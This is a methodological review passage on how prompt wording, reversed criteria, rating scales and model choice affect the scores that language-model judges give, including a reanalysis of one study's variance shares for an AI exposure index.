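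These tests don't measure the main benefit that the algebra predicts, which is cancelling a constant agreement bias. Such a bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it changes neither tau nor the choice between two answers. Someone who needs only a ranking therefore has little reason to expect more from a reversed run than from a second normal one. Averaging normal and reversed runs should in theory help more with a pass mark or a published average, but this study doesn't test that. The bias would also cancel completely only if the two errors had the same size and opposite signs after re-keying, and Kim and colleagues point out that reversing a scale doesn't guarantee this.

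### Reversed criteria in medical answers

The worst results come from a test that reversed the criterion itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. Two language models, Gemma and LLaMA, answered them. Mistral 7B rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. Qwen2.5 7B then judged whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

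The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's. Bagaria and colleagues interpret this as poor sensitivity to the criterion.

Almost all the errors were in one direction. The judge ruled that the answer violated both versions in 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of LLaMA's, and that it satisfied both in 0.8% of Gemma's and 3.1% of LLaMA's. This gives an agreement bias of about −41 percentage points for Gemma's answers.

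Hwang and colleagues tested the same judge with simpler questions. Its answers contradicted each other on 16.7% of pairs, and its bias was only −2.9 points. The judge alone probably can't explain a failure rate of 68% to 83%, so the reversed criteria may be part of the cause.

One possible cause is that many of the reversed criteria were contraries of the originals rather than exact complements, so an answer could fail both. An example in the paper requires the answer to name a standard class of second-line drug and a specific correct starting dose. The exact complement is that the answer omits or gets wrong at least one of these, but a rewriter could easily produce "the answer names neither a drug class nor a dose" instead. An answer that names the class but no dose fails both versions, and a judge that marks it as failing both is correct. Checking by hand that the meaning has been reversed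 might miss this problem, but marking a sample of answers by hand under both versions would show how many fail both.

The judge was weak at this kind of work, though. In a companion test, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to satisfy it and another written to violate it. The verdicts differed in the right direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and in the wrong direction for 17.8%. We can't learn much about inverted criteria from a judge this unreliable on direct ones. Stronger judges might do far better, as the larger models did in Hwang and colleagues' study.

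### When the prompt doesn't say which end is good

An inversion can also happen by accident. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had language models score emotional-support conversations on nine scales, one of which was called "trait contradiction severity". The name suggests that a high score means many contradictions, but on most rating scales a high score means good work.

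Two judges seem to have used the scale in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of them below 3. Huang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the prompt didn't specify whether 10 meant many contradictions or none.

Re-keying can fix this only if someone knows which judge has reversed the scale, and a person has to read some of the conversations to find out. Someone could also mistake the pattern for a difference in leniency, since one judge's scores are near the top of the scale and the other's are near the bottom. Over the full set of conversations, the correlation between the two judges' scores should be positive if one judge is merely harsher and negative if one has reversed the scale.

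The models' overall rankings with and without this scale were almost identical (Spearman's rho = 0.998). That is reassuring for the study's main results, which leave the scale out, but it is mostly because the scale is only one of nine in an average. A study that used this scale alone would not have had that protection. Averaging the two judges' scores would have made matters worse, because a 9 and a 2 average to 5.5, the same score a conversation would get if both judges found it middling. Huang and colleagues plan to rewrite the prompt with sentences that explain what the scores mean.

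## Four framings of one question about jobs: the 14, 22 and 64 per cent result

Espinal Maya tested four prompts on job tasks, three that asked the question directly and one that inverted it. The analysis of variance attributed 14% of the variance to tasks, 22% to prompts and 64% to the residual. These shares are inconsistent with the correlations published alongside them, most likely because the inverted scores went into the analysis without being reversed to match the others.

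### The index and the test

The test checked an index of how far generative AI can help in each occupation. *Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reports that the baseline prompt gave the 18,796 task statements an average score of 48.8, with a standard deviation of 12.1. That companion paper uses the index to study the pay of 105,517 workers in Colombia. It treats the index as a measure of the skills that AI makes more productive, such as judgement and complex communication, and tests whether workers earn more for those skills where firms use more AI. The answer could change if the occupations were in the wrong order, but not if all their scores shifted by the same amount.

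For the prompt test, Espinal Maya compared 329 tasks that had scores under all four framings (1,316 scores). The table gives Spearman's rho for each pair of framings, before re-keying.

| | Baseline | Productivity gain | Counterfactual value | Resistance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| Productivity gain | 0.77 | 1 | 0.61 | −0.75 |
| Counterfactual value | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1 | −0.33 |
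| Resistance to AI | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.33 | 1 |

Espinal Maya concludes that the choice of prompt changes the scale of the scores but preserves the rankings. The paper describes the rankings as highly consistent once the resistance scores are re-keyed, and states that task variance dominates prompt variance.

The last statement contradicts the published shares, since the task share (14%) is smaller than the prompt share (22%). But whether rankings hold depends on how the task share compares with the residual (64%), because a prompt effect moves all the tasks together. That comparison is far worse. Taken at face value, it would mean that a task's score under one framing barely predicts its score under another.

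The correlations are much better than that, but "highly consistent" is still too strong. The next table shows the share of task pairs that change order at each correlation, calculated with the formula for normally distributed scores.

| Framings compared | Rho after re-keying | Task pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and productivity gain | 0.77 | 22% |
| Baseline and resistance | 0.75 | 23% |
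| Productivity gain and resistance | 0.75 | 23% |
| Productivity gain and counterfactual value | 0.61 | 29% |
| Baseline and counterfactual value | 0.45 | 35% |
| Counterfactual value and resistance | 0.33 | 39% |

On average, 29% of pairs of tasks change order between two framings, compared with the 50% expected if the framings ranked tasks independently. A single one of these prompts is therefore not a reliable way to tell which of two particular tasks AI can help with more.

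### Do the shares fit the correlations?

The calculations that follow are not Espinal Maya's. They use only the published correlations and shares.

The three correlations between direct framings add up to 1.83 and the three that involve resistance add up to −1.83, so the average of all six is 0.00 as printed and 0.61 after re-keying. If the scores are equally spread out under every framing, the relation between the item share and the average correlation implies that tasks account for (1 + 3 × 0.61) / 4, or 71%, of the combined task and residual sums of squares after re-keying, and 25% without it. The published shares give 14 / (14 + 64), or 18%.

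Unequal spreads can't explain a share of 18% if the scores were re-keyed. After re-keying, all six correlations are positive, so the covariances should be positive too, and the share can't fall below 25% however much the spreads differ. Chance is also a poor explanation, because with 329 rows of random numbers in four columns, the share would lie between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases. A share of 18% requires that tasks scoring high under some framings tend to score low under others, as happens when an inverted question hasn't been re-keyed.

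The paper doesn't specify whether the shares are sums of squares or variance components. If they are components, 18% should be close to the average correlation between framings, but that correlation is 0.61. The table covers both readings. Its last column shows how spread out the resistance scores would have to be, relative to the other three sets, to produce 18%.

| Type of share | Resistance scores | Task share with equal spreads | Relative spread needed for 18% |
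|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of squares | Re-keyed | 71% | Impossible |
| Sums of squares | Not re-keyed | 25% | 1.4 times |
| Variance components | Re-keyed | 61% | About 7 times |
| Variance components | Not re-keyed | 0% | About half |

A spread seven times as large isn't realistic, because seven times the baseline's standard deviation of 12.1 is about 85 points, and scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above roughly 50. Treating another framing as the unusual one helps little, since even counterfactual value, the easiest case, would need about six times the spread of the others. Without re-keying, however, an ordinary difference in spread is enough under either reading.

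This is strong evidence but not proof. The published correlations use ranks and analysis of variance uses the scores themselves, so a few extreme scores can affect them differently. A typing error or a different set of tasks would also explain the mismatch. Anyone with the 1,316 raw scores could settle the question by running the analysis with and without re-keying.

If missing re-keying is the only problem, then with equal spreads and the prompt share held at 22%, tasks would account for about 55% of the total sum of squares and the residual for 23%. As variance components, the shares would be roughly 44% for tasks, 27% for prompts and 28% for the residual. Task variance would then exceed prompt variance, as Espinal Maya states, so that claim may be correct even if the reported shares are wrong.

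Re-keying could also change the prompt share. If the three direct framings each averaged 45 and the resistance framing averaged 60, re-keying would turn the 60 into 40 and shrink the gap from 15 points to 5. If the resistance framing had also averaged 45, re-keying would turn it into 55 and create a 10-point gap. The 22% is therefore as doubtful as the other two shares, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how far rewording a prompt moves the scale. The 64% isn't reliable evidence that scores from language models are mostly noise, either.

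### Is counterfactual value the same construct?

In these data, the counterfactual framing, which asks how the value of the work would change, agrees least with the other three, with an average correlation of 0.46 after re-keying. The inverted question correlates at −0.75 with both the baseline and productivity gain, almost as strongly as those two correlate with each other (0.77), even though resistance to AI is not the exact complement of how much AI can help.

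Counterfactual value correlates at 0.61 with productivity gain, 0.45 with the baseline and 0.33 with resistance. With 329 tasks, the standard error of each correlation is at most about 0.05, so the differences are too large to be due to chance. Less reliable answers to the counterfactual question would not explain them either. The other three framings agree with one another about equally well, so extra noise would weaken all three correlations about equally. The counterfactual question seems to share something with the productivity question that the other two lack, perhaps an emphasis on economic gain.

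The wording gives good reason to expect that. The most widely cited exposure score, as *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains, depends on whether a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the result. The value of the work can change differently. A translator may finish routine product descriptions in half the time, but clients may now pay less for them. An adviser may save no time but give better advice, which is worth more. The first task would score high on time saved and low on the change in value, and the second would do the reverse.

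A counterfactual question also has to specify the alternative. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven language models rate the same 18,796 tasks, using a prompt that describes the imagined AI system in detail. The system can browse the web and use office software through the worker's account, but it cannot access company data or custom software. They still had to decide how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. With half credit, the usual choice, their calibrated index counts fewer exposed workers than the older benchmark, and with no credit it counts more. They argue that no data can settle how much credit to give. If a scoring prompt leaves the alternative open, the judge has to choose one and may choose differently for different tasks, which would appear in the analysis as an item-by-prompt interaction.

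Kishore's rule that different wordings must measure the same construct gives a reasonable case for leaving out the counterfactual value framing. The other three framings have an average correlation of 0.76, and about 23% of task pairs change order between two of them. But the case must be based on what the question means, because dropping a framing for disagreeing with the rest would make almost any set of prompts look consistent.

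Averaging the framings improves the ranking with or without the fourth, counterfactual value. At an average correlation of 0.61, the mean of all four re-keyed scores has a reliability of 4 × 0.61 / (1 + 3 × 0.61), or 0.86. We would expect that mean to correlate at 0.86 with the mean of four other framings of the same kind, so about 17% of pairs would swap order, compared with 29% between two single framings. The mean of the three framings without counterfactual value is slightly more reliable, at 0.90. High reliability does not establish that either average measures the right property, and the four-framing average partly measures changes in value.

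Studies that ask different models the same question help show how large these disagreements between framings are. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate the AI exposure of the same job tasks with the same rubric. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The levels differed far more, with the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 ranging from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

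Espinal Maya also had Claude Sonnet 4 use the original question to rescore 3,666 of the tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had already rated. The two models' scores had a Spearman's rho of 0.75 and differed in level by 8.6 points. Asking about productivity instead of help therefore changes the order of the tasks about as much as asking a different model the original question.

### From tasks to occupations

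Espinal Maya applies the conclusion about rankings to occupations, but the correlations are between scores for individual tasks. The US database lists 923 occupations, so 329 tasks average about one for every three occupations, which is far too few to score occupations under each framing and compare their rankings.

Averaging may still make the order of occupations steadier than the order of tasks, unless a framing shifts the scores for a whole kind of work. For example, the counterfactual prompt might lower the scores of most clerical tasks if the model predicts that they will lose value once AI can do them. The published test has no term for the interaction between occupation and framing, so it can't rule this out.

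Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño provide some indirect support for the claim. They asked a different question, how much of a task a worker can hand over to an AI agent, but their occupation scores broadly agreed with two earlier exposure measures. The Pearson correlations were 0.93 with the time-saving score described above and 0.89 with an index that experts had built from the abilities each occupation requires. Both were higher than the range of 0.40 to 0.80 that they had registered in advance.

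Much of that agreement probably comes from the contrast between office and manual work. The share of task weight that an agent could at least partly take over was 81.8% for managers and 12.3% for elementary occupations such as labouring. Almost any sensible question about AI will put those two groups in the same order. The correlations provide much less information about whether accountants rank above lawyers.

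This matters especially for the Colombian wage study, whose earlier mapping between US and Colombian occupations was so coarse that it reduced 440 occupations to nine sets of tasks, as Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño disclose. Occupations with the same set get the same score, so the index ranks nine broad groups. Each group's score averages about 2,000 of the 18,796 tasks, so the order of the groups may well stay the same when the framing changes, but that can't be evidence that the order of the 440 occupations would too. The newer mapping, which uses the international classification of occupations, keeps 403 distinct sets.

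The follow-up study also tested framing directly, but by changing the general instructions to the model rather than the scoring question. It rated 1,500 tasks once with a neutral introduction and once with the software's default, which describes the model as a coding agent with tools. Ratings run from 0 for no meaningful role to 3 for full delegation. The kappa in the table penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The repeat-run figures come from a separate sample of 100 tasks.

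| Model | Mean, neutral | Mean, default | Kappa, neutral and default | Kappa, repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.04 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Sonnet's ratings rose by half a level, and the share of tasks rated at partial delegation or above went from 37.6% to 56.8%. This looks like the shift in scale that Espinal Maya describes, but kappa falls both when the overall level shifts and when tasks change order, so we can't tell from the 0.60 how much reordering there was. The reordering is clearer for Haiku, whose mean hardly moved even though its two sets of ratings agreed less than repeat runs did. Some tasks must have gone up while others went down, and a rule that prompts only move the scale doesn't account for that.

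Mouchel and colleagues' results are closer to Espinal Maya's conclusion. They gave the models extra material with each task, including news and research passages and a description of the workplace, and found that it mainly shifted the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. The ranking still changed somewhat, because the added context moved exposure towards higher-paid occupations.

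Running the other three framings on every task would cost about fifteen dollars, at about five dollars each. Each occupation would then have a score under all four framings, and the rank correlations between those scores would directly measure how much the framing affects the ranking of occupations.

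## How large the prompt component is, and why published figures differ

Published estimates of the share of variance due to prompts range from under 1% to 57%, with Espinal Maya's doubtful 22% in between. Much of the disagreement is only apparent, because the figures are percentages of different quantities. The rest comes from differences in the wordings, items, rating scales and models the studies used.

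### The figures side by side

One essay study produced both the largest figure and some of the smallest. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had three language models mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities on a percentage scale. They built 27 prompts by combining three options for each of these features:

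- criteria: no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric for the assignment
- calibration: nothing about other marks, the usual distribution of grades, or that distribution plus a warning that language models bunch their marks near the mean
- strategy: an immediate mark, separate judgements of content, evidence and clarity before the mark, or a choice of grade band and then a mark within it

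Each prompt's root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far a model's marks typically lie from the human ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the criteria accounted for 57% of the variance in RMSE among the 27 prompts. The strategy accounted for 35% with GPT-5.4 and 32% with Claude Opus 4.6, and the calibration accounted for 24% with Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates are rough because each rests on only 27 values. The 95% interval for the 57% estimate runs from 29% to 78%.

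Corsi and colleagues also analysed the essays individually and found that all the prompt features together accounted for 2.0% of the variance with Gemini, 1.2% with Claude and 0.4% with GPT.

By contrast, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts that ask for ideas, not the prompts that score them. They asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas.

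| Study | Material | What varied | Share due to prompts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues, by essay | 153 essays | 27 scoring prompts, separately for 3 models | 0.4% to 2.0% | Variance of single scores |
| Corsi and colleagues, by prompt | The same essays | The same prompts and models | 24% to 57% for each feature with a clear effect | Variance in RMSE among the 27 prompts |
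| Lin | 189 interviews about depression | Instructions, models, answer formats, transcript versions | 7.7% | Variance of single scores |
| Messing, AILuminate | 141 chatbot answers, judged for safety | 5 scoring prompts, 3 judges | Under 0.5% | Variance of the average score |
| Messing, MMLU | Answers to 200 test questions | 4 prompts for answering, 3 models | 2.7% | Variance of the average score |
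| Hardy and Kim | School lessons | Prompting strategies, 16 models | 15%, including the choice of model | Variance in the squared gap between ratings and learning gains |
| Haase and colleagues | Uses for a plastic bottle | 10 prompts for producing ideas, 12 models | 36.4% for originality, 4.2% for the number of ideas | Variance of single responses |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | 1,946 earnings calls | 7 models, one fixed prompt | Not measured (models: 33.4%) | Variance of single scores |

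Only two of these analyses, Lin's and the essay-by-essay one, report how much of the variance in a single score comes from the scoring prompt. Their figures range from 0.4% to 7.7%, and some of Lin's instructions also changed the rules of assessment. On this limited evidence, the prompt component is usually a few per cent of single-score variance. A small prompt component doesn't guarantee stable rankings, because those depend on the item-by-prompt interaction.

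It is unclear whether the essay figures include differences between essays. Corsi and colleagues report partial eta squared, which normally excludes these differences, but they also remark that essay quality dominates the variance, which suggests they included them. If they excluded them, the prompts' share of the total variance would be even smaller.

### Shares of different quantities

The 57% for Gemini is a share of the variance in RMSE between prompts, so it doesn't show how large that variance is. If all 27 prompts had an RMSE between 6.0 and 6.1, the criteria could still account for 57% of the variance among them.

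The differences were substantial. At one university, the best combination of prompt and model had an RMSE of 5.84 and put 74% of the essays in the right grade band. The worst had an RMSE of 10.94 and put 48% in the right band. It was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have produced an RMSE of 6.95.

Corsi and colleagues warn that picking the best and worst combinations after seeing the results exaggerates the gap between them. These combinations also used different models at all three universities, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that a prompt may move each mark by only 2 or 3 points and still make a large difference across a whole year group. But raising every mark by 3 points can't change the RMSE by more than 3, and the RMSE gaps were between 3.8 and 5.1. The rest must come from changes of model, or from changes that affected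 some essays more than others.

Messing's shares describe the variance of an average, such as a chatbot's overall safety score. Averaging over more items reduces the item and residual variance but not the prompt variance, so the prompt's share grows. For an average of 100 items like those in the invented example, all scored with one prompt, items contribute 533.3 / 100 = 5.3 and the residual contributes 1, while the prompt contributes the full 83.3. The prompt accounts for 93% of the variance of the average, compared with 12% for a single score.

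The same calculation can convert a published share back to a share for single scores. Messing's 72.2% for differences between MMLU questions is for an average over 200 questions and four prompts. Undoing the averaging gives 200 × 72.2 = 14,440 for questions and at most 4 × 2.7 = 10.8 for the prompt component. For a single answer, the prompt component is therefore less than a thousandth of the question component. This is expected because a model gets a given question either right or wrong, while its average accuracy under the four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

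Averaging also reduces run-to-run noise. On AILuminate, this noise was a large component of the variance of single safety scores, but it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average because the average covered so many calls.

Hardy and Kim's 15% is a share of yet another quantity, the variance in the squared gap between each rating and the pupils' learning gains. A rating half a point too high has the same squared gap as one half a point too low, so two prompts can give different ratings without adding to this variance.

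Every prompt in the creativity study asked about the same object, a plastic bottle. Because none of the variance could come from differences between items, the shares from prompts, models and run-to-run noise were necessarily larger. The prompts' share also varied widely by outcome. Prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality, since several of them asked for unusual ideas, but only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas, which none of them was designed to change.

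### Which wordings count as equivalent

The size of the prompt component depends on which wordings a study admits. Kishore requires only that the wordings measure the same construct, while Messing also requires the same rubric, answer format and level of reasoning, among other things. The 27 essay prompts fail Messing's test because their rubrics differ and some require more reasoning than others. Corsi and colleagues measured the effect of prompt design decisions rather than the effect of paraphrasing.

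One unsuitable prompt can greatly inflate the estimated prompt component. Messing tried a fifth prompt on MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format. A study that kept it would have reported a large prompt effect that came mostly from cut-off replies.

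#### One pair of business models

Researchers in business strategy use language models to label company documents and business plans. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, report that small design choices can shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They repeatedly gave a language model the same descriptions of two business models, A and B, and asked which was more likely to succeed. The table shows how far each change moved the average probability of choosing A.

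| Change to the prompt | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "More likely to succeed" becomes "a better idea" | 0.3 |
| Synonyms | 3.2 |
| "More likely to succeed" becomes "better written" | 12.7 |
| A famous backer instead of an unknown one | 12.7 to 13.2 |
| The model answers as a founder instead of an investor | 15.8 |
| Verbs become nouns | 16.5 |
| Clauses change order, compared with four other phrasings | 8.4 to 28.1 |
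| The model answers as an environmental activist instead of an investor | 69.4 |
| The model answers as an environmental activist instead of a founder | 85.1 |

The largest shifts came from giving the model a different role. An activist and a founder may reasonably judge a business by different standards, so these prompts arguably measure different constructs. Rewordings meant to preserve the meaning produced shifts of about 3 to 28 points, which is the fairer range to quote for sensitivity to wording.

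Even so, some of those rewordings moved the answer more than switching to a clearly different question about which description was better written. A model can give different answers to prompts that a person judges to have the same meaning.

All these figures come from one pair of descriptions. Rewording will shift a model's choices more easily when it picks the two options about equally often than when it nearly always picks one, so other pairs might move much less. The experiment also can't separate a prompt component from an interaction between prompt and item. A rewording may have made the model more likely to choose whichever option is labelled A, or more likely to choose that particular business. Repeating the test on many pairs, with the labels swapped half the time, would distinguish the two.

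#### Very similar wordings

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 similar prompts on 2,780 articles in health and the life sciences. Google's Gemma3 27b scored each article's research quality from 1 to 4, using only the title and abstract. Many of the prompts differed only slightly, for example by using "rate", "grade" or "assess" instead of "score".

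Among prompts with the same meaning, the average Spearman correlation with an expert's scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. Each correlation used the mean of ten runs per article, so run-to-run noise probably explains little of the difference. One researcher supplied all the expert scores, so they are an imperfect standard, but they were the same for every prompt.

These differences are in the order of the articles, so a study could find a prompt component close to zero for such wordings and wrongly conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter.

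Very similar paraphrases can also understate the variation that other researchers would introduce. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's study, the quality of judging prompts varied about six times as much when people wrote them as when language models did. Ten paraphrases from a language model will probably vary less than prompts written by ten colleagues.

### How much the items differ

A less varied set of items lowers the item share and raises the prompt share, even with the same judge and prompts. Suppose the items in the invented example were essays of mixed quality, and a second study uses only those that passed an entrance test. Suppose also that this cuts the item component to a tenth of its original size and leaves the other components unchanged.

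| Sample | Item component | Prompt component | Residual component | Item share | Prompt share | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed essays | 533.3 | 83.3 | 100 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Essays that passed | 53.3 | 83.3 | 100 | 23% | 35% | 42% |

The prompt share triples, although the wordings shift the scores by the same amount in both samples. The standard deviation of the prompt effects is about 9 points in each (the square root of 83.3). This standard deviation is easier to compare between studies than a percentage, provided the studies use the same scale.

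KR-20, the reliability coefficient for checklists in Zhu's simulation, depends on the spread of the items in the same way. It involves only one prompt, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

Each simulated answer had its own chance of meeting each of the ten points on a checklist. Zhu drew these chances from a range centred on 50% and widened the range step by step, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

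| Range of chances | Average KR-20 |
|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.01 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.10 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.32 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.52 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.68 |

A less accurate judge can match a more accurate one on KR-20 if it gets a more varied set. KR-20 was 0.457 with 20% of verdicts wrong and the widest range, and 0.451 with 10% wrong and the next widest range. Zhu also calculated KR-20 for 180 written answers whose correct verdicts were known. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would also have received a mediocre score.

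This matters when researchers use a reliability figure to decide whether a model is adequate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, for example, takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that this reliability also increases with the variety of the samples. The same model might therefore score below 0.7 on one collection of samples and above it on another.

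A low item share is still a useful warning for anyone ranking those particular items. In the invented example, the expected correlation between scores from two prompts drops from 0.84 for the mixed essays to 0.35 for the essays that passed. The judge's ranking of the essays that passed depends more on the prompt wording, even though the judge itself is no worse.

Two of the data sets above have little variety of this kind. In Messing's safety analysis, 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the variation came from the few borderline answers. In the study of research articles, one typical run with whole-number scores gave 2,643 of the 2,780 articles a 3, so most of the differences between articles were probably lost in the scoring. When the prompt allowed fractional scores, Gemma used 14 to 18 different scores, and the correlations with the expert's scores tended to rise.

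### The rating scale

Researchers can also change a scale in ways other than reversing its numbers. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested 16 scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Each scale allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and was either signed, such as −5 to +5, or unsigned, such as 0 to 10.

Five models used the scales to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The researchers converted all scores to a 0 to 1 range and compared scales that differed in only one respect. They also divided the range into equal thirds (for toxicity, "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic") and counted how many texts moved from one third to another.

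| Change to the scale | Average movement on the 0–1 range | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Changing the scale moved a score by about a tenth of the range and put about one text in five in a different category.

Some of this movement is unavoidable rounding. A three-point scale allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion, so rounding would move evenly spread scores by 0.125 on average. Jo and colleagues found a movement of 0.146 between decimals and whole numbers on three-point scales, most of which rounding could explain. With 21 points, rounding would move evenly spread scores by only about 0.013, but the actual movement was 0.078.

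Run-to-run noise may explain part of the remaining difference. Kim and colleagues subtracted the variation between repeated runs when they measured the effect of reversed scales. Jo and colleagues didn't subtract it, and they ran three of the five models at temperature 1.0. Their figures are therefore an upper limit for the effect of the scale itself.

The movements also don't show how often texts changed rank. For sentiment, the Spearman correlation between the models' scores and human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.95 on every scale, with the lowest values on three-point scales restricted to whole numbers, so the order of the reviews must have been fairly stable. The movements would therefore affect a count of negative reviews more than a ranking of the reviews.

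#### Toxicity on signed scales

The choice of scale mattered most for toxicity. Between 29% and 40% of the comments changed category, depending on which feature of the scale changed, compared with 13% to 15% of texts for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Using negative numbers had the largest effect. When the scales allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third of the scale on signed scales, but 12% to 22% on unsigned ones.

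Political leaning and sentiment each have two poles and a neutral midpoint. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, so it isn't clear what a score of −5 would mean. Under the prompt's instructions, a comment with no toxicity should get the lowest score, but on signed scales the models seem to have used 0 instead.

A mildly toxic comment might get a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which converts to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge treats 0 as "not toxic" on a scale from −5 to +5 and again gives a 2, the score converts to 0.7, in the top third of the range. Using only the upper half of the scale shifts and compresses the scores without changing their order, but mixing scores from the two scales in one data set would still put comments in the wrong order.

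Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for properties that range from absent to strong, with the lowest number meaning absent. This seems sensible, but toxicity was the only such property they tested, and they acknowledge that other differences between the three tasks may have contributed to their results.

#### Rubrics didn't help

Half of the runs used a prompt with a detailed rubric, which asked for scores on several aspects of the property before the final score. The rubric made almost no difference to how stable the scores were: for every kind of change to the scale, the results with and without it differed by no more than 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points for changes of category. This suggests that the models were not sensitive to the scale because of vague criteria.

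The problem probably arises when a model turns its judgement into a number, a step the rubric doesn't specify. Each prompt labelled the points of the scale, but only with short phrases such as "slightly toxic". The experiment doesn't rule out that worked examples of each score would help.

### The model and its reasoning effort

A prompt component estimated with one model may not apply to another. In Messing's safety analysis, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, but the interaction between prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%. Rewording changed how strict the judges were, but it affected them differently, so the changes largely cancelled out across the three.

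If one wording raises judge A's scores by 10 points and lowers judge B's by 10, an analysis of both judges together will find no overall prompt effect, but an analysis of either one alone will find a large one. A study with a single model can't separate the effect a wording has across models from the effect specific to that model, so its prompt component includes both. This is one reason studies with one model may report larger prompt components than studies with several.

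Messing's largest component was the choice of judge, at 43.8%, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. For anyone using only one of those judges, the choice of judge would matter more than the choice among the five wordings.

Corsi and colleagues found that different features of the prompt mattered for different models, and they conclude that no universal recipe exists. A result that is statistically significant for one model and not for another is weak evidence that the two models differ, especially with 27 values for each. But their analysis of individual essays, which used far more data, also suggested that the models differ. The study of research articles also found that the best prompts for Gemma were almost the worst for a small ChatGPT model. The choice of prompt hardly affected two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1.

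#### Different models with one prompt

Boustanifar and Mansouri kept the prompt for each measure fixed, so their figures show how much the model alone matters. The earnings calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% of the variance in integrity scores. The share was lowest, at 4%, for the proportion of managers' words that were specific, such as names, dates and sums of money.

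That last result is surprising, because the prompt gave the models an explicit counting rule. The models broke the rule in different ways. The median number of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and the models' word counts ranged from a tenth of the true figure to more than twice that figure. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. A more precise prompt can't make scores agree if the models can't carry out its instructions.

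The researchers had newer OpenAI and Google models score 250 of the calls again with the same prompts, and the two companies' models agreed more closely. The correlation between them rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the proportion of specific words and from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered. For sentiment, it was already 0.91 and rose to 0.92. A decomposition from 2025 may therefore overstate how much current models disagree, particularly on tasks that involve counting, although the newer models still disagreed.

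#### More reasoning

Many current models can do more or less reasoning before they answer. Jo and colleagues repeated their 16 scales with three open models at three levels of reasoning effort. Going from the lowest level to the highest reduced the average movement between scales by 0.006 to 0.016, compared with a typical movement of about 0.1.

With more reasoning, the share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for the switch between signed and unsigned scales and by 1.1 points for the switch between decimals and whole numbers. For changes in the number of points, it didn't fall on average, and with Qwen3.8 27B it rose from 19.1% to 22.0%. More reasoning seems to help only a little, and it is expensive when there are many items. The experiment varied only the scale, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes scores less sensitive to other changes of wording.

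### Human raters are sensitive to wording too

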